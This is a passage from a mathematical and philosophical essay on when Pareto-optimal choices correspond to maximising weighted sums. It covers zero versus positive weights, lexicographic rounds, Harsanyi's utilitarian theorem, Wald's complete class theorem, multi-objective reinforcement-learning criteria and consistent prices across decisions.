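The argument fails if some weights are zero. Suppose the earlier option that scores (8, 0) is also available, and the weights are 1 and 0. This option and C tie for first place with 8 points each, even though C dominates it. An agent with these weights ignores the second objective, so it may choose the dominated option and lose a point on that objective without gaining anything on the first.

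Options like this are still weakly Pareto-optimal. If another option were strictly better on every objective, it would have a larger weighted sum, because at least one weight is positive. In a convex set, every weakly Pareto-optimal point also maximises some weighted sum with nonnegative weights. The earlier proof works here if Q contains only the points that are better than s\* on every objective. According to Che and colleagues, Menahem Yaari settled for weak Pareto optimality in 1981 because it allowed this exact match between optimal points and points that maximise a weighted sum.

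Requiring positive weights would rule out (8, 0), but it can also rule out Pareto-optimal choices. In an example from Che and colleagues, two people divide one unit of each of two goods. The first person's utility is the amount of good 1 they get. The second person's utility is the square root of their amount of good 1, plus their amount of good 2. If the first person gets all of good 1 and the second gets all of good 2, their utilities are (1, 1). This is Pareto-optimal, since the second person could gain only by getting some of good 1, which would lower the first person's utility.

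No positive weights lead to this division. The square root rises infinitely steeply at zero, so a small enough amount of good 1 adds more to the weighted sum when the second person has it than when the first does. If w₂ is no more than twice w₁, the best amount to give the second person is (w₂/(2w₁))². This is 1/400 of a unit with weights of 10 and 1, and 1/40,000 with weights of 100 and 1, but it is never zero. Only a weight of zero on the second person makes (1, 1) a maximum, and then it ties with wasteful divisions such as (1, ½), in which half of good 2 goes to the first person, who has no use for it.

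### Optima as limits of positive weights

As the second person's weight shrinks towards zero, the utilities in this example get arbitrarily close to (1, 1). Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that, in any closed convex set, every Pareto-optimal point is the limit of a sequence of points that each maximise a weighted sum with positive weights.

A limit of points that each maximise a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto-optimal when there are two objectives, but not always when there are three. The following counterexample simplifies one that Che and colleagues adapt from Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. The available points are the quarter-circle (sin θ, cos θ, 0), with θ from 0° to 90°, the point V = (0, 1, 1), and all lotteries among them. The point with θ = 10° is about (0.174, 0.985, 0). It maximises the weighted sum with weights of 0.174, 0.985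 and 0.0076, scoring 1 while V scores about 0.992. Every other angle strictly between 0° and 90° also has suitable positive weights, as long as the third weight is small enough. But as θ shrinks to zero, the points approach K = (0, 1, 0), which is not Pareto-optimal because V dominates it.

For closed convex sets, Che and colleagues order the four groups of points by inclusion: U⁺⁺ ⊆ Uᴾ ⊆ cl(U⁺⁺) ⊆ U⁺.

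| Set | Points in it | A point that isn't in the previous set |
|---|---|---|
| U⁺⁺ | those that maximise a sum with positive weights | |
| Uᴾ | Pareto-optimal points | (1, 1) in the two-goods example |
| cl(U⁺⁺) | U⁺⁺ and all limits of its points | K |
| U⁺ | those that maximise a sum with nonnegative weights | (1, ½) in the two-goods example |

So positive weights miss some optima, nonnegative weights admit some points that aren't optimal, and taking limits doesn't give an exact match either.

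### Finite problems with lotteries

With finitely many options and lotteries over them, every Pareto-optimal point maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. We can prove this with the linear programme from the previous section, whose largest total gain is zero at a Pareto-optimal point. By the duality theorem of linear programming, we can replace the constraint that each gain gᵢ is at least zero with a suitable reward of λᵢ ≥ 0 per unit of gᵢ without raising the maximum. Then Σᵢ (1 + λᵢ)gᵢ ≤ 0 for every lottery, so the current point maximises the sum with weights 1 + λᵢ, all of which are at least 1.

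Che and colleagues use geometry instead. With finitely many options, the attainable set is a *polyhedron*, a shape with flat sides and finitely many faces (its corners, edges and sides). U⁺⁺, the set of points that maximise a sum with positive weights, is made up of whole faces. Each face is closed, and a union of finitely many closed sets contains all its limits, so U⁺⁺ equals cl(U⁺⁺). Uᴾ lies between these two sets, so it equals them both.

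The positive weights may have to be very unequal. Suppose the agent could also choose an option scoring (7.99, 5). C, which scores (8, 1), would still be Pareto-optimal. But picking C would mean giving up 4 points on the second objective to gain 0.01 on the first, so the first weight would have to be at least 400 times the second.

In other problems, maximizing the weighted sum gives a Pareto-optimal result even when some weights are zero. This is true for a closed set that is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight parts, because no two points can tie for the maximum. It is also true for an economy in which everyone's utility is concave and everyone always wants more of every good. If a person with zero weight held anything of value, giving it to someone with a positive weight would raise the weighted sum. A maximum therefore leaves the zero-weight person with nothing,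 which is harsh but Pareto-optimal.

### Maximising in rounds

Che and colleagues showed that the Pareto-optimal points of any closed convex set are exactly those an agent can choose by maximising several weighted sums in turn. The agent first finds all the points that maximise one weighted sum, then picks from these the points that maximise a second, and so on. Weights may be zero in the earlier rounds, but they must all be positive in the last. The agent never needs more rounds than there are objectives.

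Two rounds are enough for the goods example. In the first, weights of 1 and 0 leave every division that gives the first person all of good 1, including wasteful ones. In the second, weights of 1 and 1 leave only (1, 1).

A survivor must be Pareto-optimal. If a point v dominated it, v's weighted sum would be at least as large in every round, so v would also reach the last round. All weights are positive in that round, so v would have a strictly larger sum and eliminate the supposed survivor.

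The other direction takes more work. Start with a Pareto-optimal point s\*.

1. Add to S every point that is no better than some attainable point on any objective. This doesn't change which points are Pareto-optimal, and it ensures that the first weights are nonnegative.
2. Find weights that s\* maximises, and keep only the points that tie with it. If the tied set still contains points that aren't Pareto-optimal, find new weights that s\* maximises within that set and that eliminate some of the others. By a theorem of convex geometry, repeating this eventually leaves only a face of Pareto-optimal points around s\*.
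3. The new weights may be negative on an objective that already had a positive weight. To correct this, add a large multiple of the previous round's weights. All the remaining points tie on those weights, so adding them doesn't affect any comparison.
4. Each round removes at least one dimension from the set, which limits the number of rounds. In the last round every weight is positive. If an objective had never received any weight, the final set would include points that differ from s\* only by being worse on that objective, and these aren't Pareto-optimal.

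This resembles a *serial dictatorship*, in which people take turns choosing their favourite of the options that earlier choosers left open. When an optimum with two objectives needs two rounds, we can always describe the rounds as two such turns. Che and colleagues give an example with three objectives in which one that counted in the first round has to count again in the second, so we can't always divide the objectives into groups that take separate turns.

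The published version, *“Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2024), keeps the result and adds a one-round method. This method uses hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than every positive real number, called *infinitesimals*. If the second person's weight in the goods example is an infinitesimal, no positive real amount of good 1 is worth moving to them, but the weight still breaks ties in their favour. Using several rounds has the same effect with ordinary numbers, because objectives that first count in a later round matter infinitely less than those that count from the start.

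### Corners and flat parts

How much an observer can learn from the weights depends on the shape of the frontier. At a corner such as C, many weights are consistent with the choice. No option has a larger weighted sum than C whenever w₁ ≥ w₂, so someone who sees the agent choose C can conclude only that one unit of the first objective is worth at least one unit of the second, though it could be worth a thousand.

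On a flat part, the same weights fit many choices. If the agent chooses (6, 3), which lies between C and D, the weights must be equal. But equal weights don't explain why it chose (6, 3) rather than (4.5, 4.5) or C, since all of these have a sum of 9. A second round of maximisation can't single out (6, 3) either, because any new weights would leave the tie in place or pick one of the ends.

An agent that relies on weights alone will therefore rarely compromise when the frontier is straight. Its choice jumps from D to C as w₁/w₂ rises from just below 1 to just above it, with a tie at exactly 1.

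Where the frontier curves smoothly, points and exchange rates match one to one. On the quarter-disc, the point (6, 8) maximizes the weighted sum only when the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4.

These differences matter to anyone who reads the weights as a measure of importance. Diffractor's forum post *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* describes the proof as a way to reverse-engineer from an outcome how much each player matters to the collective utility function. This works on a smooth frontier, but at a corner like C any ratio of weights from 1 upwards fits the outcome. The weights also depend on the units of utility. Multiplying all of one player's utilities by 100 divides that player's weight by 100, although nobody's choice or influence has changed.

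### Other functions with the same maximum

Pareto-optimal points also maximise functions that aren't weighted sums. Among all lotteries in the running example, (4.5, 4.5) has the largest product of scores, 20.25. Unlike the sum, the product has no other maximum, so maximising it would explain why an agent chooses this point from the flat part of the frontier. The point (6, 3) maximises the *weighted product* u₁^(2/3) × u₂^(1/3), in which each score has an exponent.

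This works for any point s\* with positive scores that maximises a sum with positive weights. Let W be the weighted sum at s\*, and give objective i the exponent ψᵢ = wᵢsᵢ\*/W, which is its share of that sum. For (6, 3) with equal weights, the shares are 6/9 and 3/9. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so for every attainable point u with nonnegative scores:

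∏ᵢ (uᵢ/sᵢ\*)^ψᵢ ≤ Σᵢ ψᵢuᵢ/sᵢ\* = (Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ)/W ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the weighted product at u divided by the weighted product at s\*, so no attainable point has a larger weighted product than s\*.

Economists model bargaining with weighted products, where the exponents represent the parties' bargaining power and zero is what each party gets if talks fail. In *Supplement to “Near” Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2024), Che and colleagues show that, when the attainable set is closed and convex, a point with positive scores is Pareto-optimal exactly when it can result from a sequence of such bargains. An observer could therefore describe the same choice as the outcome of negotiations or as the maximum of a weighted sum.

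The supplement also considers functions that take the smallest of several weighted sums. In the two-goods example, the smaller of u₁ and (u₁ + u₂)/2 reaches its maximum of 1 only at (1, 1). So maximising one ordinary function once picks out a point that no weighted sum can pick out alone.

Without lotteries, a Pareto-optimal option that maximises no weighted sum can still maximise a non-linear function. Among the five original options, E maximises no weighted sum of the scores, but it has the largest minimum score, 4, and the largest product of scores, 16. Every Pareto-optimal point s\* with positive scores maximises the smallest of the ratios uᵢ/sᵢ\*, whatever the shape of the option set. All the ratios are 1 at s\*, and no point can have a smallest ratio above 1, because it would be better than s\* on every objective.

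So a preference for the linear description needs a reason other than Pareto-optimality. One possible reason is that a weighted sum gives the same ranking wherever each scale has its zero. The product ranks B above C, by 9 to 8. If we add 10 to every score on the second objective, it ranks C above B, by 88 to 39. The plain sum ranks C above B by three points in both cases. If the zero point is arbitrary, as it often is for utilities, this reversal counts against the product. In bargaining, the zero point may not be arbitrary, because it marks what each party gets without a deal.

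Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers turned this idea into a theorem, which Che and colleagues restate. Suppose that a complete and transitive ranking of all possible score points satisfies three conditions:

- it ranks every point above the points it dominates;
- it stays the same if we add a constant to all scores on an objective, or multiply all scores on all objectives by the same positive number;
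- if it ranks one point strictly above another, it still does so after any small enough change in the scores.

An agent that meets all three conditions ranks points by a weighted sum with positive weights. If we weaken the third condition so that the ranking only has to withstand small changes in at least one of the scores, the agent may also rank points by several weighted sums in turn. Only the first condition follows from taking Pareto improvements. An agent that picks E over C and D when it can't use lotteries still takes every Pareto improvement available, and it would need another reason to accept the other two conditions.

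## Deciding what the objectives stand for

So far the objectives have been columns of numbers. They might be the utilities of different people, one agent's payoffs in different possible states of the world, or the amounts of different things that one agent values. The geometry is the same in all three cases, but the weights can express how much each person counts, how probable each state is, or how much of one thing the agent would give up for another. Each interpretation requires assumptions beyond the geometry.

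### Adding up people's utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used a theorem about weighted sums to defend utilitarianism. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, states it with three conditions on preferences over lotteries:

- each individual's preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms;
- the group's preferences obey them too;
- if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

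The axioms require preferences to rank every pair of lotteries (completeness). If lottery A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C (transitivity). If A is better than B, and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing A and B each with the same chance of C must not change which of them is better (independence).

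Under these conditions, the group's utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities: u = c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢuᵢ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to show where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, meaning she finds an apple as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is likewise s. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We want to find x, the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

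1. Compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the *together* plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the *apart* plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Under both plans, each person has an even chance of a coconut, so neither cares which plan the group uses. By the third condition, the group is indifferent too.
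2. The together plan has an expected utility of x/2 for the group. So x must equal the group's utility for an apple and a coconut plus its utility for a coconut and a strawberry.
3. Let w be the group's utility if Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut. As long as Bob gets a coconut anyway, he doesn't mind whether Ann gets an apple or a banana with probability a, and neither does she. The group's utility for an apple and a coconut is therefore wa. Similarly, its utility for a coconut and a strawberry is vs, where v is its utility if Bob gets a banana and Ann gets a coconut.
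4. So x = wa + vs.

This derivation assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob, an assumption Harsanyi didn't state explicitly until 1992. Hänni's proof doesn't need it and covers any finite set of outcomes. Hänni writes each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome, and subtracts from the group's list the part that a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' lists can reproduce. If there is a remainder, we can use it to shift a little probability between outcomes in a way that leaves every individual's expected utility unchanged but raises the group's. That would contradict the third condition, so there is no remainder.

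The third condition allows negative weights. For example, a group whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities is indifferent whenever they all are. If the group must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, we can choose weights that are all nonnegative. If it must prefer every Pareto improvement, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The hyperplane theorem starts from a single Pareto-optimal choice, and its weights may not fit the group's other choices. Harsanyi's theorem starts from a group that already ranks all lotteries as an expected utility maximiser would, and gives one set of weights that fits the whole ranking. It therefore can't show that a group ought to rank lotteries this way. Suppose a group ranks lotteries by the product of its two members' expected utilities. As long as these are positive, the group prefers every Pareto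 improvement. In the running example, it is indifferent between C and D, whose products are both 8. By the independence axiom, it should find an even chance of C or D just as good, but it prefers that lottery, whose product is 20.25. The group isn't an expected utility maximiser, and the Pareto condition gives it no reason to become one.

### What the weights between people mean

In the fruit example, Ann's weight is w, the group's utility when she gets her favourite fruit and Bob gets his least favourite. The theorem shows that a group whose preferences meet the conditions has implicitly settled on a value for w, but not what that value should be.

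The weights depend on the units of utility, and we could choose units that make them all equal to 1. So "everyone counts equally" has no clear meaning until we put people's utilities on a common scale.

d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, discuss two further problems. One is that several sets of weights may fit the same ranking. If two members have identical preferences, for example, we can divide their combined weight between them however we like. The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if for every member there are two lotteries between which that member alone is not indifferent.

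The other problem, which Amartya Sen raised, is that the weights may depend on the utility functions we are adding, in which case the formula isn't really utilitarian. To avoid this, d'Aspremont and Mongin require one rule that ranks options from the utility numbers alone, whichever numbers we use to represent people's preferences. If the rule must also ignore who has which number, the weights are equal. But under such a rule, doubling Ann's numbers can change the group's ranking even though her preferences haven't changed, so someone must first choose numbers that make Ann and Bob comparable.

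Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether these utilities measure well-being at all, since they represent only preferences over lotteries. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.47, but if one has 10 units and the other has none, the total is only about 3.16. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would call these outcomes equally good, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is higher for the equal split, which fits *prioritarianism*, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

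Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept this objection and consider ways to complete the argument. One is to assume that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being, which makes utility a linear function of well-being. John Broome, who calls this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis, admits that it looks implausible at first. It implies that people have no reason to refuse a fair double-or-nothing bet on all their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetric. This seems a weak reason, as everyone could just as well share a mild aversion to risk.

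Broome and Hilary Greaves also suggest that well-being may have no natural unit. In Greaves's analogy, a box that is "twice the size" of another could have twice the side length, twice the surface area or twice the volume. If well-being is equally indefinite, we can use choices between lotteries to define its unit, and adding up utilities then means adding up well-being. But this makes utilitarianism true partly by definition, and we could choose other units, such as years of healthy life or the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice.

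Even without these additions, the theorem links how people should treat risk to how a group should treat inequality, which are often seen as separate questions. If utility is the square root of well-being, a person should prefer 5 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or none, and a group of two should prefer 5 units each to 10 for one and none for the other. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions therefore can't recommend caution to individuals and also be indifferent to inequality between them.

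Egalitarians can reject the first step of the fruit argument. The apart plan guarantees that one person gets a coconut while the other gets something better, whereas the together plan always treats them alike. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may prefer the together plan even though Ann and Bob don't. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists who consider accepting the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but rejecting it for lotteries.

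### Groups that nearly satisfy the Pareto condition

The 2026 version of *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that if a group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility is close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose that whenever every member finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for y is at most ε above its utility for x. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with nonnegative weights and an added constant, is always within ε/2 of the group's utility. Conversely, if some such sum is always within ε/2 of the group's utility, the group never violates the Pareto condition by more than ε. If the set of lotteries is compact (closed and bounded, when there are finitely many outcomes) and the utilities are continuous, the maximum difference between the group's utility and the closest such sum is exactly half of the group's largest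 violation.

In an example from the paper, a group's two members have opposite preferences over three outcomes. One member has utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and the other has 0, 1 and 1. Suppose the group's own utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1. Both members are indifferent between the last two outcomes, so the group violates the Pareto condition by 0.1. Weighting the members' utilities by 0 and 0.95 gives 0, 0.95 and 0.95, which are all within 0.05 of the group's utilities. But if the group's utilities were 0, 0 and 1, the violation would be as large as the range of its utility, and no weighted sum would fit better than a constant.

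A group that maximised the weighted sum instead of its own utility would lose at most ε, because the sum can be off by up to ε/2 for each of the two options it compares. The sum and the group's utility could still often rank options differently if many options are nearly equal. The result relaxes only the Pareto condition, so the group and its members must still maximise expected utility.

### Payoffs in different states of the world

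Abraham Wald's complete class theorem applies the same geometry to a single agent that doesn't know which state of the world it is in. Each objective is the agent's payoff in one possible state. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) presents the theorem with an example that we can adapt to a farmer choosing a crop before a summer that may be dry or wet.

| Crop | Payoff if dry | Payoff if wet |
|---|---|---|
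| Millet | 10 | 1 |
| Potatoes | 2 | 2 |
| Rice | 1 | 10 |

No crop dominates another, but tossing a fair coin between millet and rice gives an expected payoff of 5.5 whether the summer is dry or wet, so the toss dominates potatoes. Let p be the probability of a dry summer. The expected payoff is 1 + 9p for millet and 10 − 9p for rice. The better of these is at least 5.5 whatever p is, so no probability makes potatoes the best choice. Millet is best when p is at least ½, and rice when p is at most ½.

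Wald's theorem generalises this. In a problem with finitely many states, observations and actions, if no other rule dominates a decision rule, then that rule maximises the expected payoff for some assignment of probabilities to the states. These probabilities are the weights of the earlier theorem, rescaled to add up to 1.

The theorem also covers policies that respond to evidence. Suppose the farmer hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time in both dry and wet summers. Planting millet after a dry forecast and rice after a wet one has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 in either kind of summer. This policy is optimal when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If p is above 0.8, the farmer should plant millet whatever the forecast. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because a dry summer is then more likely than a wet one even after a wet forecast. The weights therefore act as *prior*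 probabilities, which the farmer holds before hearing the forecast.

Demski states that a rule is undominated if and only if it is optimal for some prior. But a prior that gives a state zero probability has the same flaw as a zero weight, because a dominated rule can tie for best. For example, a farmer who is certain of a dry summer has no reason to avoid a millet variety that does as well as another in dry summers but fails in wet ones.

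Demski prefers this argument to the usual ones for using probabilities. In a *Dutch book* argument, an agent with inconsistent beliefs accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In a *money pump*, an agent with circular preferences loses money through a series of trades. Demski objects that agents may never face these bets and trades. The complete class theorem, by contrast, shows that another rule would serve the agent better in the problem it actually faces.

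However, the coin toss improves on potatoes only in expectation, like the toss between C and D that dominates E. So the argument works only for a farmer who already cares about expected payoffs within each state. If we count "dry and heads" and "dry and tails" as separate states, the toss no longer dominates potatoes. Demski proposes treating coin tosses as part of the world in this way and deriving the probabilities from further assumptions about preferences, but the post only sketches how.

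Beliefs are also hard to separate from units. If we multiply all payoffs in dry summers by 10, a farmer who is willing to toss a coin between millet and rice appears to give a dry summer a probability of 1/11 instead of ½. To interpret the weights as beliefs, we must know that a unit of payoff is worth the same to the farmer in both kinds of summer, much as we needed a common scale for Ann and Bob. Once we have that scale, evidence can help the farmer choose the weights, whereas weights between people depend on moral judgements or bargaining. Demski also cautions that utilitarian "social utility" and one agent's expected utility are not the same thing, even though they share the same mathematics.

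### Several things that one agent values

A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* objected that Pareto improvements in what a person values can be disastrous. In the commenter's example, a person needs both food and water, and the number of days they survive is the smaller of the two amounts plus a thousandth of their sum. With 100 units of each, they survive for 100.2 days. Tossing a coin between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 units of water looks like a Pareto improvement, because it gives an expected 500 units of each, but the person would end up with only one of the two and die after a day.

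The same thing happens if the value of an outcome is the product of its scores. In the running example, E scores (4, 4) and has a product of 16. An even chance of C or D raises both expected scores to 4.5, but the product is 8 either way, so the expected value falls by half. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E[·] is the expected value and the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. Here the product of the expected scores is 20.25, but the covariance is −12.25. Expected scores don't reveal that the high scores never come together.

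Several people replied that food and water were the wrong objectives. The person wants to survive, so the objectives should include days survived, and the coin toss is plainly bad by that measure. The critic agreed that everything should reduce to a single utility function, but pointed out that this function need not be a weighted sum of the things people usually list as their values, such as their own happiness and everyone else's.

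As a safeguard, Nisan assumes in a footnote to the theorem's original statement that if several actions give the same expected value on every other objective, the agent will choose the one with the highest expected value on the remaining objective. The critic thought that someone who survives for a number of days equal to food times water would meet this condition, because with exactly 3 units of water they would want as much expected food as possible. But the condition only holds the *expected* amount of water fixed. A lottery that gives C with probability 4/7 and D otherwise has expected scores of (5, 4). It matches E on the second score and beats it on the first, yet its expected product is 8 instead of 16. The critic accepted this and asked whether the things people think of as separate values meet the condition. The reply was that they almost certainly don't.

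Harsanyi's theorem shows how demanding the condition is. Here the objectives take the place of the theorem's individuals, and the agent takes the place of the group. If an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same expected scores, its utility must be a weighted sum of the scores. So an expected utility maximiser that wants every Pareto improvement in expected food and water must value a weighted sum of the two. An agent that values the product of food and water is right to refuse some of these improvements.

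### Expected scores or expected utility

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who train software agents with a separate reward for each objective, distinguish two ways of applying a utility function u to an uncertain list of scores X:

- *scalarised expected returns* (SER) apply the function to the average scores: u(E[X]);
- *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) apply it to each outcome and then take the average: E[u(X)].

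If u is the product, both criteria give E a value of 16. For the coin toss between C and D, SER gives 20.25 and ESR gives 8, so the toss is better than E under SER and worse under ESR. If u is a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same value, because averaging a weighted sum gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the averages.

The right criterion depends on when the user benefits from the scores. *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of commuters. Some want to keep travel costs within a monthly budget and arrive on time at least 75% of the time, so they care about averages and SER suits them. Others can't be late on any day, so each trip matters separately and they need ESR. Storage can make the same difference for food and water. Someone who tosses the coin every day and can store both will have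 close to 4.5 units of each per day in the long run, which is better than E. Someone who tosses it once, or can't store anything, should choose E.

Röpke's *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026) cites evidence that real preferences are often non-linear, for example when travellers balance time, cost and comfort or when farmers balance profit and risk. Designers of learning agents therefore can't assume that the choice between SER and ESR makes no difference. A user whose utility rises with every score will prefer a Pareto improvement in expected scores under SER, but may not under ESR. Röpke therefore also develops methods that compare whole distributions of outcomes, including one for expected utility maximisers.

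Röpke also reports a 2024 result by Subramani and colleagues that SER with a suitable utility function can reproduce any ranking of policies under ESR. This can't be true if the objectives stay fixed. A guaranteed (4.5, 4.5) and the coin toss have the same expected scores, so SER must rank them equally. Their expected products are 20.25 and 8, so ESR ranks them differently when utility is the product. But if we make the product an objective, SER can reproduce the ESR ranking.

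An agent that uses SER with a non-linear function, such as the product, can accept every Pareto improvement in expected scores. But it breaks the independence axiom, as did the group that ranked lotteries by the product of expected utilities. An ESR agent with the same function obeys the axiom but must refuse some of these improvements. An agent can accept every Pareto improvement and obey the axiom only if it uses a weighted sum.

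### A test for admitting an objective

Before adding a quantity to its list of objectives, an agent should ask whether it would always want that quantity's expected value to be higher when the expected values of all the other objectives stay the same. If not, a Pareto improvement on that list isn't necessarily an improvement for the agent.

Sometimes changing the scale is enough. If an agent is cautious about food, and its need for food doesn't depend on how much water it has, it can score food by usefulness (for example, the square root of the amount) instead of by weight. When the value of one quantity depends on the amount of another, the agent usually has to combine them into one objective, such as days survived.

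Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum but does not avoid this, because maximising the expected logarithm involves a different attitude to risk from maximising the expected product. For example, an agent might have to choose between a certain product of 16 and an even chance of 4 or 36. The lottery has the higher expected product, 20, but its expected logarithm is only the logarithm of 12, so an agent that maximises the expected logarithm will turn it down.

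Fairness is a harder case. Suppose an agent has one sweet to give to Alice or Bob and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. If we list only the children's expected utilities, the options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and no weighted sum of these utilities is higher for the toss than for both outright gifts. If the two gifts are equally good, preferring the toss also violates the independence axiom, which is why some critics of Harsanyi, such as Peter Diamond in 1967, rejected that axiom for groups.

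When Wei Dai raised fairness in the comments on Nisan's post, someone replied that the toss could be part of the outcome. We could then add fairness as a third objective that scores 1 if a toss decides who gets the sweet and 0 otherwise. This objective passes the test, and the toss now wins if the children have equal weights and fairness has any positive weight. But the hyperplane theorem needs a mixture of two options to score the average of their scores, and choosing at random between the two outright gifts scores 1 for fairness even though each gift scores 0.

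One suggestion in the discussion was to give the agent a separate coin that it has no values about, so that it can randomize between options without changing how fair they are. The mathematics then works again, but only if the agent has no preferences about how it decides, which is unlikely if it values fair procedures.

Another hard case is a party that opposes whatever the others want. Suppose that 100 people would all gain from a policy, and we add a contrarian whose utility is minus the sum of theirs. A change that raises the total for the 100 is then no longer a Pareto improvement, because the contrarian loses. Even a contrarian who has the opposite preferences to just one member makes every option Pareto-optimal, as long as that member is never indifferent between two options, because every change then harms one of the two.

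The group can still act, because the Pareto condition requires it to prefer Pareto improvements but doesn't forbid other changes. If each of the 100 has a weight of 1 and the contrarian has a weight of k, the weighted sum is (1 − k) times the total utility of the 100. The condition allows k to be below 1, so that the group ranks options exactly as it would without the contrarian, or above 1, so that it ranks them in reverse.

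The test can't settle whether to include the contrarian either, because nobody can raise the contrarian's expected utility while everyone else's stays the same. Hänni suspects that we should accept the Pareto condition only when people's preferences concern their own welfare, which would be a reason to leave out a contrarian motivated by spite. But a similar rule would also exclude preferences that come from generosity.

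A contrarian might instead oppose whatever the group chooses. Their utility for an option would depend on whether the group picks it, so we couldn't score the option before the decision, and their utility wouldn't count as an objective.

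## Keeping one exchange rate across many decisions

An agent can choose a Pareto-optimal option in every decision and still end up with a total that a different series of choices would dominate. This happens when it trades its objectives at different exchange rates in different decisions.

### One price for a life

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include these three.

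| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses who insert central lines | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| Liver transplant for a boy called Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he could do the reverse and save 102 more lives, with $890,000 left over. Yudkowsky argues that if no such swap is possible, Robert's choices must fit a single price per life. For example, he might have funded everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more.

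Robert values money only for the lives it could save elsewhere. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and may just rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save more lives. If he funds every project below $500,000 per life, rejects every project above $600,000 and has no options in between, any price in that range fits his behaviour.

We can derive the condition exactly if Robert can divide his money as finely as he likes. Let Lᵢ(mᵢ) be the number of lives that programme i saves with mᵢ million dollars, and suppose each extra dollar saves fewer lives than the one before. The *marginal rate* Lᵢ′(mᵢ) is the number of extra lives saved per extra million dollars at the current level of spending.

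1. Suppose programme 1 has a higher marginal rate than programme 2, and programme 2 has some money. Moving a small amount δ from programme 2 to programme 1 saves about δ(L₁′ − L₂′) more lives. So if no improvement remains, every funded programme has the same marginal rate λ, and every unfunded programme has a rate of at most λ.
2. Conversely, suppose the rates meet this condition, and compare any other plan that spends the same total, with nᵢ for programme i. Because returns diminish, Lᵢ(nᵢ) ≤ Lᵢ(mᵢ) + λ(nᵢ − mᵢ). When we add this up over all programmes, the λ terms cancel, so the other plan saves no more lives.

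Suppose two programmes save 40√m₁ and 30√m₂ lives when they receive m₁ and m₂ million dollars, and Robert has $25 million for both. If he gives $9 million to the first and $16 million to the second, each saves 120 lives, but extra money would save about 6.7 lives per million in the first programme and only 3.75 in the second. If he swaps the two amounts, the programmes save 160 and 90 lives, ten more in total, and extra money would save 5 lives per million in either. The price of saving one more life is then $200,000, although the average cost per life saved is only $100,000.

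A donor whose gift is too small to change the marginal rates should give all of it to the programme with the highest rate. In *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan similarly recommends against splitting donations among charities.

### When prices can differ

Many projects can't be partly funded. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Robert may have to pass up a $200 million project that would save 100,000 lives because he can't afford it. Robert may also have $4 million left when the next-best project would save 15 lives for $5 million, so he has to fund one that saves 8 lives for $4 million instead. Yudkowsky maintains that Robert is still buying the best options he can afford at a consistent price.

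That isn't always true. Suppose Robert has $10 million and can choose among three projects. One saves 13 lives for $6 million, and the other two each save 10 lives for $5 million. His best plan is to fund the two $5 million projects, which save 20 lives at $500,000 per life. But he then turns down a project he could afford that costs only about $462,000 per life, so no single price per life fits his choices. If he could fund part of a project, he would fund the $6 million one and four-fifths of another, and save 21 lives. His actual choice, like E in the running example, is optimal only because he can't mix options.

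The error is small when each project is small compared with the budget. If Robert funds projects from the lowest cost per life up and stops at the first one he can't afford, he falls short of the best plan by fewer lives than that project would have saved.

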